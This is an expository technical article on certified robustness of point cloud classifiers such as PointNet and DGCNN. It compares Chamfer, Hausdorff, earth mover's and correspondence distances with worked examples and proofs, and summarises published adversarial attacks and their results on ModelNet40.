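# Certified robustness of point cloud classifiers under Chamfer, Hausdorff and other permutation-invariant distances

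## Point cloud classifiers and what a robustness certificate promises

A point cloud is a finite collection of points in space, usually three-dimensional. Laser scanners and depth cameras record shapes in this form. A computer stores a 1,024-point cloud of a chair as a matrix with 1,024 rows and 3 columns, one row per point and one column per coordinate. Shuffling the rows can change every entry of the matrix, but the matrix still describes the same chair, because the order of the points carries no information about the shape.

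A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes such a cloud and returns a category, such as chair, lamp or airplane. Like image classifiers, these networks make mistakes when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. Research on certified robustness tries to prove, for a given input, that no change up to a certain size can alter the category. Such a proof needs a way to measure size, and comparing the clouds row by row would give an enormous distance between the original chair and the shuffled one. Some distances ignore the order of the points, including the Chamfer distance (roughly, the average gap between a point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud) and the Hausdorff distance (the largest such gap). The guarantees researchers can prove under these distances depend partly on how the classifier works.

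### How a network reads a set

Feeding the raw matrix to an ordinary network works badly. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) tested this on a benchmark with 40 object categories. A multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) reached 24.2% accuracy on unsorted points and 45.0% on sorted points. They argue that sorting cannot solve the problem in general because, under any ordering of points in several dimensions, a tiny movement can send a point to a distant row. A recurrent network, which takes in the points one after another, reached 78.5%.

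Their own design avoids order altogether. A first network, h, turns each point separately into a feature vector of 1,024 numbers, with the same weights for every point. Pooling then merges all these vectors into one by keeping the largest value in each coordinate. A second network, g, turns the pooled vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. For a cloud X this gives

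f(X) = g( max over x in X of h(x) ).

In a toy case with three points and two features, h might return (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). The pooled vector is then (0.7, 0.9), whatever the order of the points. The third point contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output. Qi and colleagues call the points that do contribute critical points, and they prove that a pooled vector with K coordinates depends on at most K of them. This partly explains why PointNet lost only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when they deleted half of each cloud at random. An attacker would not delete at random, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, used the critical points as a list of what to remove.

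The mean and the sum also ignore order, so either could replace the maximum. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy and average pooling 83.8%. The complete PointNet, which reached 89.2%, has two extra components that compute an alignment from the whole cloud and apply it to the points and their features. What happens to one point then depends on all the others, so the formula above no longer describes the network. A proof that starts from the formula therefore covers the plain 87.1% version but not the complete one.

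*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours (20 in the standard setting), computes features from each linked pair, and takes the maximum of these features over each point's links. After every layer, it finds the nearest neighbours again by comparing feature vectors, so the two armrests of a chair can become neighbours even though they are far apart in space.

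### The two usual benchmarks

Most accuracies in this field are measured on ModelNet40. *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced the parent collection, ModelNet, with 151,128 computer-drawn models in 660 categories. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models from 40 of these categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. The usual preparation, which Qi and colleagues followed, samples 1,024 points evenly from each model's surface and scales the cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. Certified radii are measured on this scale, so a distance of 0.05 is one twentieth of the radius of the sphere around the object.

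Drawn models are clean and complete, but real scans rarely are. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ScanObjectNN, a dataset of 2,902 objects in 15 categories, taken from scans of indoor scenes, with holes, uneven density and occlusion. The hardest variant also shifts, rotates and rescales the box that cuts each object out of its scene, which removes parts of the object and includes some background. PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.2% on ModelNet40 to 79.2% on the scanned objects without background and 68.2% on the hardest variant. DGCNN's fell from 92.2% to 86.2% and 78.1%. The scan results are for networks trained on scans. When trained only on ModelNet40, every network in the comparison classified fewer than half of the scanned objects correctly.

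These accuracies have since been surpassed. *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025) reports a 19.1% improvement in overall accuracy over PointNet++, a direct successor of PointNet, on the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN. The improvement on ModelNet40 is 3.9%, because accuracy on its drawn models had little room left to rise.

A classifier can be accurate on clean data, or robust to one kind of change, and still fail under another. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared ten architectures across five domains and found that the networks built to ignore rotation were the most robust to changes of pose, but ranked among the lowest on noise in four of the five domains. Random noise is also a mild test compared with an attack, because an attacker looks for the worst case.

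### Attacks and certificates

An adversarial example is a changed cloud that lies within an allowed distance of the clean one but receives a different label. The perturbation set contains every changed cloud that the attacker may submit, for example every cloud within distance 0.1 of the clean one. An attack searches this set for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient of the class scores. A certificate is a proof that the set contains no adversarial example.

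The true robust radius is the distance up to which the label never changes. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of interesting size, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that complete verification is NP-complete even for common feed-forward networks. Instead, successful attacks give upper bounds on the radius and certificates give lower bounds. If an attack changes the chair's label with a cloud at distance 0.30, and a certificate covers every cloud within 0.05, then the true radius is at least 0.05 and below 0.30. A failed attack proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. Brau and colleagues recount that many defences looked strong until somebody tuned the attack.

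*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) describes an attack as giving an upper bound on the radius of a single input, and a certificate as giving a lower bound. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding bounds for a whole test set: certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack.

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance for which a method has proved a certificate. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius at least that large. If a classifier labels 88 of 100 clouds correctly, and 60 of those have a certified radius of 0.05 or more, its certified accuracy at 0.05 is 60%. Each of the other 28 may have an adversarial example within that distance, or the proof method may have been too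 weak to rule one out. Certified accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases.

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, as Brau and colleagues stress, but not that it is correct. A chair that the network confidently classifies as a toilet may have a large certified radius, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct labels. The guarantee also covers only the perturbations in the specified set, so a certificate against small movements of existing points guarantees nothing about a cloud with one extra point.

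### From a score margin to a radius

Several methods produce certificates. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input. Another method only requires dividing one number by another.

The first number is the Lipschitz constant, L: the largest factor by which a function can stretch distances between its inputs. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r moves the score vector by at most L × r. The second number is the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. The label cannot change while the margin stays above zero. With ordinary l2 distances for both inputs and scores, Brau and colleagues give the certificate as

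radius = margin / (√2 × L).

The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the score vector moves only by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. A movement of length s then narrows the gap by √2 × s. For an ordinary input vector with top scores 5.0 and 2.2 and L = 2, the margin of 2.8 gives a radius of 2.8 / (1.414 × 2), or about 0.99. If we know only that each score separately has Lipschitz constant L, the top score can fall by L × r while the runner-up rises by L × r, so 2 replaces √2.

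A large margin alone doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the Lipschitz constant L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Chiron and colleagues make the same point about rescaling scores after training. It is hard to find a tight bound on L. The standard bound multiplies the constants of the individual layers, which is safe but usually far too pessimistic, so the certified radii are tiny. Designers therefore constrain each layer during training, commonly to a constant of 1, and also train for large margins. Some components are hard to constrain this way. For example, standard dot-product attention, the core of transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

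Brau and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition for any two metric spaces, meaning any two collections of objects that each have a proper distance defined on them, so the argument doesn't require the input to be a vector. In principle, one can replace the l2 distance with a distance between point sets, but one must then prove a Lipschitz constant under the new distance.

### Why row-by-row distances fit clouds badly

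Most methods inherited a coordinate-wise distance from images. It compares point i of the clean cloud with point i of the changed cloud. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018), an early study of attacks on PointNet, writes such a change as x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the shift of point i, and measures the shifts with an l2 norm.

Certificates commonly use ε to bound either the length of each point's shift or the Frobenius distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate differences. If each of 1,024 points moves by ε, the Frobenius distance is √1024 × ε, or 32ε. The same ε therefore allows much larger total changes under the per-point bound, so it matters which bound a certificate uses. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes its guarantee as one against global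 l2 changes, but its formal definition bounds each row separately.

Both versions depend on the order in which the points are stored. Suppose the chair is centred at the origin and the mean squared distance of its points from the centre is 0.25. After a random shuffle, row i holds a point drawn uniformly from the whole cloud. The expected squared distance between a row's old and new points, averaged over the rows, is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, since the cross term vanishes for a centred cloud. Over 1,024 rows this adds up to 512, so the Frobenius distance is typically about 22.6. Moving every point by 0.02, which changes the shape slightly, gives a distance of 32 × 0.02 = 0.64. The shuffle leaves the shape unchanged but produces a distance about 35 times as large.

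A bigger budget would not fix this. As Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) explain in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, a perturbation set wide enough to include every reordered copy also includes different objects that ought to get a different label. In the chair example, a Frobenius budget of 22.6 would let an attacker move every point by 0.7 in a sphere of radius 1, which could destroy most of the chair's shape.

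The distance is also undefined when the number of points changes, because a matrix with 1,024 rows cannot be subtracted from one with 1,030. Scanners often return different numbers of points, and an attacker who adds points is a natural threat that has no counterpart in images of fixed size. Padding the shorter matrix with repeated points would make the distance depend on which points were repeated and which rows they were put in. For their attacks that add points, Xiang and colleagues replaced the row-by-row norm with measures of the Chamfer and Hausdorff kind, which use the distance from each point of the changed cloud to its nearest original point and so need no pairing of rows.

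## How Chamfer, Hausdorff and matching-based distances compare two point sets

There are two common ways to compare point clouds without relying on the order of their rows. The first considers every way of pairing the points of one cloud with the points of the other and uses the pairing that gives the smallest distance. The correspondence distance and, for clouds of equal size, the earth mover's distance work this way. The second measures the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, as the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances do. All four distances are zero between a chair and a copy with its rows reordered. They can differ widely from one another if the copy has one stray point, or if some of its points have moved from the seat to the legs.

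### The cheapest pairing

Let X and Y be clouds of N points each, and let a pairing π give every point xᵢ of X its own partner π(xᵢ) in Y. There are N! pairings, one for each order of Y's rows. The correspondence distance is

d_corr(X, Y) = min over π of √( Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − π(xᵢ)‖² ),

which is the Frobenius distance after the best reordering of Y. Take four points on a line, X = {0, 1, 2, 3}, and store them again in reverse. The rows now differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the Frobenius distance is √20, or 4.47. Pairing each point with its own copy gives a correspondence distance of 0.

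Taking a minimum over pairings may look like one convenient repair among many. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that it is the only one that meets three reasonable requirements. Their argument covers any data with a symmetry that a group can describe. A group of transformations contains the option of doing nothing, contains an inverse for each of its members, and still contains the result when one member follows another. The reorderings of N rows form such a group. Schuchardt and colleagues start from an ordinary distance d that ignores the symmetry, such as the Frobenius distance, and look for a better distance d̂ with these properties:

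- **Invariance.** Transforming the changed input leaves the distance as it was: d̂(x, g·x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g in the group. Without this, a label could be stable for every cloud in the perturbation set and still flip when someone shuffles one of those clouds.
- **No increase.** d̂(x, x′) is at most d(x, x′). Sensor noise and measurement errors are small under the original distance, and they should stay small under the new one.
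- **Maximality.** d̂ is the largest function with the first two properties. A function that is zero for every pair of inputs is invariant and never exceeds d, so something has to rule it out.

The proof is short. Let γ be any function that satisfies invariance and no increase. Then, for every g,

γ(x, x′) = γ(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′).

Since this holds for every g, γ(x, x′) is at most the minimum of d(x, g·x′) over the group. That minimum is itself a valid candidate, because the group includes the identity, so the minimum never exceeds d(x, x′), and transforming x′ beforehand only reorders the values being minimized. It is therefore the unique largest candidate. For the Frobenius distance and reorderings, it is the correspondence distance. Reordering both clouds in the same way doesn't change the Frobenius distance, so shuffling the clean cloud doesn't change the correspondence distance either.

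Schuchardt and colleagues give a reason to use distances of this kind when defining robustness, though they do not claim to have invented them. The theorem leaves two choices open, the first of which is the group. If the group includes rotations and translations as well as reorderings, the minimum becomes the registration distance, which compares two clouds after the best rigid alignment. Whether that is sensible depends on the task. A rotation-invariant distance may suit outlining cell nuclei, but Schuchardt and colleagues point out that it would not distinguish a handwritten 6 from a 9.

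The other choice is the starting distance, which can add up the points' squared shifts, average the shifts or keep only the longest. The theorem gives a unique order-independent distance only once this choice is made. When each point's counterpart is known, *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) measures a change by the average length of the shifts. Minimising that average over reorderings also satisfies all three requirements, and gives the earth mover's distance for clouds of equal size. Starting from the longest single shift gives a third distance, usually called the bottleneck distance.

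### Moving mass between clouds

The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats each cloud as a pile of mass 1, spread equally over its points. If X has m points and Y has n, each point of X holds 1/m and each point of Y must receive 1/n. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, write the distance as

EMD(X, Y) = min over F of Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖,

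where Fᵢⱼ is the mass that travels from xᵢ to yⱼ. No Fᵢⱼ may be negative, the masses leaving each xᵢ must add up to 1/m, and those arriving at each yⱼ must add up to 1/n.

When both clouds have N points, some cheapest plan sends the whole mass of each point to a single partner. The formula then reduces to the average shift under the best pairing:

EMD(X, Y) = min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − π(xᵢ)‖.

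The two sets can also differ in size. Suppose an attacker deletes the last point of X = {0, 1, 2, 3}, leaving {0, 1, 2}. Each original point holds a mass of 1/4 and each remaining point must hold 1/3, so mass shifts along the whole line. The point at 0 keeps its 1/4 and receives 1/12 from the point at 1. The point at 1 keeps its other 1/6 and receives 1/6 from the point at 2. The point at 2 keeps its last 1/12 and receives the whole 1/4 from the point at 3. Each transfer covers a distance of 1, so the EMD is 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 0.5.

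Nikolentzos and Skianis also study a matching distance, which adds up the shifts instead of averaging them. For two clouds of M points, they prove that it equals M times the EMD. When the clouds differ in size, each surplus point adds its distance from the origin. The distance from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 1, 2} is therefore 3, but it rises to 13 if both clouds are moved 10 units to the right. Because an extra point at the origin adds nothing, they prove that the matching distance is a metric only for clouds that do not contain the origin. On benchmark clouds scaled to a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, a surplus point would add almost nothing near the centre and 1 at the surface.

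The EMD also fails to distinguish some point clouds, because it depends on the proportion of points at each location rather than their number. The clouds {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1} both have half their mass at each location, so their EMD is 0. Nikolentzos and Skianis classify the EMD as a metric on sets without repeated points and, once repeats are allowed, as a pseudometric, which is a distance that can be zero for two different objects.

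### The nearest neighbour

For a point x and a cloud Y, let gap(x, Y) be the distance from x to the closest point of Y. The two-sided, unsquared distances are then

Hausdorff(X, Y) = max( max over x in X of gap(x, Y), max over y in Y of gap(y, X) ),

Chamfer(X, Y) = max( mean over x in X of gap(x, Y), mean over y in Y of gap(y, X) ).

These formulas are from Kim and colleagues, and "Chamfer distance" and "Hausdorff distance" refer to these versions below unless a variant is named. Several points may share one nearest neighbour, so the clouds can differ in size, which is partly why Kim and colleagues adopted the two distances.

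Neither the Chamfer distance nor the Hausdorff distance depends on the order of the points. Schuchardt and colleagues minimize a starting distance d over all reorderings. If d is either of these two distances, every reordering gives the same value, so the minimum equals d. They therefore regard both distances, and earlier results that use them, as compatible with their definition of robustness.

A few small changes on a line show how far the distances can diverge.

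| Clean cloud | Changed cloud | Frobenius | Correspondence | EMD | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | same points, reversed | 4.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 13} | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| {0, 0, 0, 1} | {0, 1, 1, 1} | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2} | undefined | undefined | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

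When the point at 3 jumps to 13, its nearest original point is 10 away, so the Hausdorff distance is 10. The Chamfer distance is the larger of two averages, one in each direction. Averaging the gap of 10 with three zeros gives 2.5. In the opposite direction, the original point at 3 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour at 2, which gives an average of 0.25, so the Chamfer distance is 2.5. The more points a cloud has, the less a single outlier raises the Chamfer distance. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one point that lands a unit away from the object raises it by about 0.001, while the Hausdorff distance becomes 1. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) give this as their reason for adding a Hausdorff term to an attack that already limits the Chamfer distance. This insensitivity to outliers is also a problem for anyone who wants to certify against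 a Chamfer budget.

In the third row of the table, both clouds occupy the locations 0 and 1 and differ only in how many points sit at each. Every point has an exact copy in the other cloud, so both nearest-neighbour distances are 0. The EMD is 0.5, because two of the four points have to move a distance of 1. A plain PointNet gives both clouds the same scores because its maximum pooling ignores repeated points, but a network that averages its features can give them different scores. Kim and colleagues begin their point-adding attack by duplicating randomly chosen points of the clean cloud, which leaves both distances at 0, and then move the duplicates.

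The last row could show two scans of the same line segment, sampled at different points. Every distance is still positive, because all of them compare the samples rather than the underlying surface. Wen and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for attacks, where an adversarial cloud may represent a deformed surface, a new sampling of the original surface, or a mixture of the two. They also note that the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances compare individual points and don't measure local curvature, so a cloud can be a small distance from the original and still look spiky.

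All of these distances are practical to compute. For two clouds of 1,024 points, the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances require at most 1,048,576 point-to-point distances. The correspondence distance and the EMD require solving an assignment problem, which takes standard algorithms on the order of N³ steps. Minimising over a group can be harder than this. Schuchardt and colleagues mention the graph edit distance, which applies the same construction to graphs. Even deciding whether that distance is below a given value is NP-hard.

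### One name, several formulas

Definitions of the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances vary between papers. The formulas differ in whether they square the distances between points, whether they measure in one direction or both, and whether they add the two directional values or keep the larger.

Xiang and colleagues square the gaps. They leave out the direction from the clean cloud to the changed one because their attack adds points without altering the original ones, so every gap in that direction is 0. They also do not let the attacker remove points, so that the cloud keeps covering the object.

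*AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) uses the same one-sided, squared formulas for an attack that moves existing points, but these formulas can miss a change because they measure in only one direction. If the point at 3 moves to 2, the cloud becomes {0, 1, 2, 2}. Every point still coincides with an original point, so both one-sided distances are 0 even though the end of the line has disappeared. They would also be 0 if all four points collapsed onto the point at 0. The main experiments in *AdvPC* avoid this problem by limiting how far each coordinate may shift. A supplementary comparison uses the one-sided Chamfer distance, but as a penalty in the attack and not as a hard limit.

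Wen and colleagues mix the conventions. Their Chamfer distance adds the average squared gaps in both directions, while their Hausdorff distance is the largest squared gap, measured only from the changed cloud. Their attack uses both, so a hole in the changed cloud can increase the Chamfer term even when it doesn't increase the Hausdorff term. The table below applies all three conventions to moving a point, which changes {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 1, 2, 13}, and to deleting a point, which changes {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 1, 2}.

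| Convention | Chamfer, point moved | Hausdorff, point moved | Chamfer, point deleted | Hausdorff, point deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 2.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Xiang and colleagues; Hamdi and colleagues | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wen and colleagues | 25.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |

Squaring enlarges the numbers in this table because the point moved by more than 1. On benchmark clouds, typical gaps are far below 1, so squaring makes the values much smaller. Suppose every point moves by 0.02 and remains closest to its old position. The Chamfer distance is then 0.02 under the formula of Kim and colleagues, 0.0004 under that of Xiang and colleagues, and 0.0008 under that of Wen and colleagues. Comparing these figures directly could make one attack seem fifty times as subtle as another, even though all three figures describe the same pair of clouds.

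A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. *PointCA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks networks that fill in the missing parts of a scan. Its abstract reports a Chamfer distance below 0.01, but the details of its distance metrics are left to a supplement. If the gaps are unsquared, they average less than 0.01. If the figure is a mean of squared gaps in one direction, the average gap could be up to 0.1, a tenth of the radius of a cloud scaled to the unit sphere.

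No conversion factor relates the squared and unsquared Chamfer distances, because squaring can reverse the order of two changes. Shifting all four points of {0, 1, 2, 3} by 0.2 gives an unsquared Chamfer distance of 0.2 and an average squared gap of 0.04. Moving only the last point, by 0.6, gives 0.15 and 0.09, so it is the smaller change by the unsquared formula but the larger by the squared one. The square root of the average squared gap is still an upper bound on the average gap in the same direction. For the Hausdorff distance, taking the square root recovers the unsquared value exactly, but if the formula measures only one direction, the other is still missing.

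The earth mover's distance (EMD) also has variants. Hamdi and colleagues sum the shifts without dividing by the number of points, so an averaged EMD of 0.02 on 1,024 points becomes 20.48 in their convention.

### Where the Chamfer distance breaks the triangle inequality

A proper distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Xiang and colleagues call their formula a "Chamfer measurement" because it violates this rule, and Wen and colleagues say the same of theirs. Squaring alone can break the rule. If three clouds each contain a single point, at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances of the two steps add up to 2, but the squared distance of the direct route is 4.

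Taking the unsquared distances doesn't solve the problem, because averaging over nearest neighbours also breaks the inequality. Consider these clouds:

- A has a single point at 0.
- B has nine points at 0 and one at 10.
- C has one point at 0 and nine at 10.

From A to B, the point at 0 has an exact match. From B to A, nine points match and one is 10 away, for an average of 1, so d(A, B) = 1. Every point of B has a copy in C and every point of C has a copy in B, so d(B, C) = 0. From C to A, nine of the ten points are 10 away, for an average of 9, so d(A, C) = 9, even though d(A, B) + d(B, C) = 1.

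The repeated points simplify the arithmetic but are not essential. If the nine points in each cluster stand 0.001 apart, each of the three distances changes by less than 0.01. The Chamfer distance fails because moving eight points from 0 to 10 adds nothing to it as long as both locations stay occupied, even though the number of points at a location affects the average.

The other distances satisfy the triangle inequality on this example. The EMDs are 1 from A to B, 8 from B to C and 9 from A to C, so the first two sum to the third. The corresponding Hausdorff distances are 10, 0 and 10. Nikolentzos and Skianis note that the two-sided Hausdorff distance, like the EMD, is a metric on sets and a pseudometric on clouds with repeats. Metrics and pseudometrics both satisfy the triangle inequality.

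The correspondence distance also satisfies the triangle inequality for clouds of equal size. Combining the best pairing of A with B and the best pairing of B with C gives a pairing of A with C. By the triangle inequality for the Frobenius distance, the distance under this combined pairing is at most the sum of the other two distances. The best pairing of A with C gives a distance no larger than that. The Chamfer distance is therefore the only one of the four that falls outside the metric spaces for which Brau and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition.

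### How the distances bound one another

For two clouds X and Y of N points each, the distances line up as follows:

Chamfer ≤ EMD ≤ d_corr / √N.

The left-hand inequality follows from the pairing π that achieves the EMD. The nearest neighbour of xᵢ in Y is at least as close to xᵢ as its partner π(xᵢ) is, so gap(xᵢ, Y) ≤ ‖xᵢ − π(xᵢ)‖. Averaging over X shows that the mean gap from X to Y is at most the EMD. The inverse pairing gives the same bound for the mean gap from Y to X, and the Chamfer distance is the larger of the two means, so it is also at most the EMD. The argument also works for clouds of different sizes if a transport plan replaces the pairing, because mass leaving a point must move at least as far as the nearest point in the other cloud.

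For the right-hand inequality, take the pairing that achieves the correspondence distance and write ℓᵢ for the length of the shift of point i. The EMD is the lowest average shift over all pairings, so it is at most the average of these ℓᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum of N numbers is at most √N times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

EMD ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ ≤ (1/N) × √N × √( Σᵢ ℓᵢ² ) = d_corr / √N.

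Both inequalities become equalities when the whole set {0, 1, 2, 3} shifts by 0.5. The correspondence distance is then 1, and dividing it by √4 gives 0.5, which equals both the EMD and the Chamfer distance. For the stray point at 13, the Chamfer distance and the EMD are both 2.5, while the correspondence distance divided by √4 is 5.

The Hausdorff distance is at most the largest single displacement under any pairing of the two sets, because each point's nearest neighbour in the other set is no farther away than its partner. If no point of a chair moves by more than 0.02, the Hausdorff distance is at most 0.02, however many points move. The largest displacement is never greater than the square root of the sum of all squared displacements, so the Hausdorff distance is also at most the correspondence distance.

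The argument of Schuchardt and colleagues can also be applied to the nearest-neighbour distances, starting from the Frobenius distance. The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances both ignore order and, by these bounds, never exceed the Frobenius distance, so they meet the invariance and no-increase conditions. They fail maximality because the correspondence distance is larger for some pairs of clouds, such as {0, 0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1, 1}. By this standard they discard more than the order of the points, in this example the number of points at each location. That may suit someone who regards a cloud as a rough outline of a surface, since this number often depends more on the scanner than on the object.

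At the same radius, a distance that gives smaller values allows a larger perturbation set. For clouds of 1,024 points, every cloud within correspondence distance 0.64 of the original is also within EMD 0.02, because 0.64 / √1,024 = 0.02, and every cloud within EMD 0.02 is also within Chamfer distance 0.02. A certificate for the Chamfer set would therefore cover the other two sets, but a certificate for correspondence distance 0.64 would not cover all of the Chamfer set.

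Some bounds also hold in the opposite direction, with a factor that grows with the number of points N. The square root of a sum of squares is at most the plain sum, so the correspondence distance under the pairing that achieves the EMD is at most N times the EMD. The largest gap is at most the sum of all gaps, so the Hausdorff distance is at most N times the Chamfer distance. The example with the stray point at 13 attains both bounds, since 10 = 4 × 2.5. For 1,024 points, converting a radius with either bound divides it by 1,024.

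No constant multiple of the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance is an upper bound on the EMD. For example, the clouds {0, 0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1, 1} have Chamfer and Hausdorff distances of 0 but an EMD of 0.5. Nikolentzos and Skianis show that when the number of points can vary, no two of the EMD, the Hausdorff distance and their matching distance bound each other up to constant factors.

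## Attacks that use Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

Attacks on point cloud classifiers use the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances as a penalty, a budget or a score. A penalty is a term in the quantity that the attack minimises, so the search balances keeping the distance small against causing a misclassification. A budget is a hard limit on the distance, and all clouds within it are equally acceptable. Researchers compute a score after the attack has finished, and the distance need not have influenced the search.

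Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the true robust radius of its input. An attack that uses the distance as a penalty usually gives a fairly close bound, because it reduces the distance for each input. An attack that uses the distance as a budget gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy of a whole test set at that distance. An attack that uses the distance only as a score may give a loose bound on each input's radius, because it was minimising something else. A low average score is hard to interpret without the success rate, because the attack may have succeeded only on the easiest clouds.

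Each bound holds only for the formula used to compute the distance. A bound from a one-sided formula also holds for the two-sided distance when an attack only adds points, but it may not hold when the attack moves or deletes points.

### Adding points under a penalty

Xiang and colleagues use a penalty. Their attacks are targeted, meaning that the changed cloud x′ must receive one particular wrong label, and they minimise

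f(x′) + λ × D(x, x′).

f is the amount by which the target class's score falls short of the highest other score, or 0 once the target leads, and D is the distance. The weight λ must be small enough for the label to change but large enough to keep the changes from being obvious, so the attack runs a ten-step binary search for λ and keeps the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

A new point could go anywhere in space, which leaves too many positions to search. Xiang and colleagues therefore start each new point as a copy of a critical point, one of the points that determine PointNet's pooled features, and then shift it by gradient steps. They choose critical points because changes there are more likely to affect the label. Copies that barely move don't alter the shape, so the reported count of added points includes only those critical points of the changed cloud that end up more than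 0.01 from the object.

The test used 25 clouds from each of ten ModelNet40 classes and aimed each cloud at the nine other classes, for 2,250 attacks. Every attack succeeded with either distance as the penalty, but the added points ended up in different places depending on the distance.

| Penalty | Average squared distance | Points added | Farthest added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 0.0105 | 88 | 0.18 |
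| Chamfer | 0.00027 | 51 | 0.42 |

The Chamfer penalty averages the gaps, so a few outliers raise it only slightly. The Hausdorff penalty depends only on the farthest point. Once one point has moved a certain distance, all the others can move just as far without increasing the penalty, which explains why the Hausdorff attack adds more points.

The original points stay in place, so these results also bound the true radius under the two-sided distances. Since the average of the square roots of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of the numbers' average, the average unsquared Hausdorff distance is at most √0.0105, or about 0.102, and the average Chamfer distance is at most √0.00027, or about 0.016. The true radii are probably much smaller, because a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, while any misclassification counts toward the true radius. For the easiest pair of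 classes, the average squared Hausdorff distance was 0.0003, so the average unsquared distance was at most about 0.017.

A tighter Chamfer bound comes from another attack by Xiang and colleagues, which moved existing points and penalized the Frobenius distance, without computing the Chamfer distance. It again succeeded every time, at an average Frobenius distance of 0.3032. For clouds of 1,024 points, the Chamfer distance is at most the Frobenius distance divided by 32, so the average Chamfer distance was at most 0.0095.

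In another version, the new points form compact clusters. One penalty keeps the points of a cluster together, and a Chamfer penalty keeps the cluster near the object. A single cluster produced the target label in 78.8% of attacks, and three clusters did so in 99.3%.

All these bounds apply only to the trained network under attack. Xiang and colleagues tested the changed clouds on a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, and counted any wrong label as a success. The second network mislabeled 7.4% of the clouds with scattered extra points from the Hausdorff attack, 7.8% of those from the Chamfer attack, and 48.3% of the clouds with three clusters.

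### Searching within a budget

Zhang and colleagues accept any wrong label but require the changed cloud to stay within a set budget. Their Chamfer distance is the average unsquared distance from each point in the changed cloud to the nearest point in the clean one. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the point coordinates, scales it to a fixed length, and moves the points in the direction that lowers the score. Without an attack, their PointNet classifies 89.2% of the ModelNet40 test clouds correctly.

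| One-sided Chamfer budget | PointNet accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86.58% |
| 0.02 | 59.21% |
| 0.03 | 39.38% |
| 0.04 | 29.25% |
| 0.05 | 9.25% |
| 0.06 | 0.00% |

The same network's certified accuracy under this one-sided distance cannot exceed 59.21% at 0.02, or zero at 0.06. The table does not directly limit certified accuracy under the two-sided distance, because some of the adversarial clouds that fooled the network may lie outside the two-sided budget.

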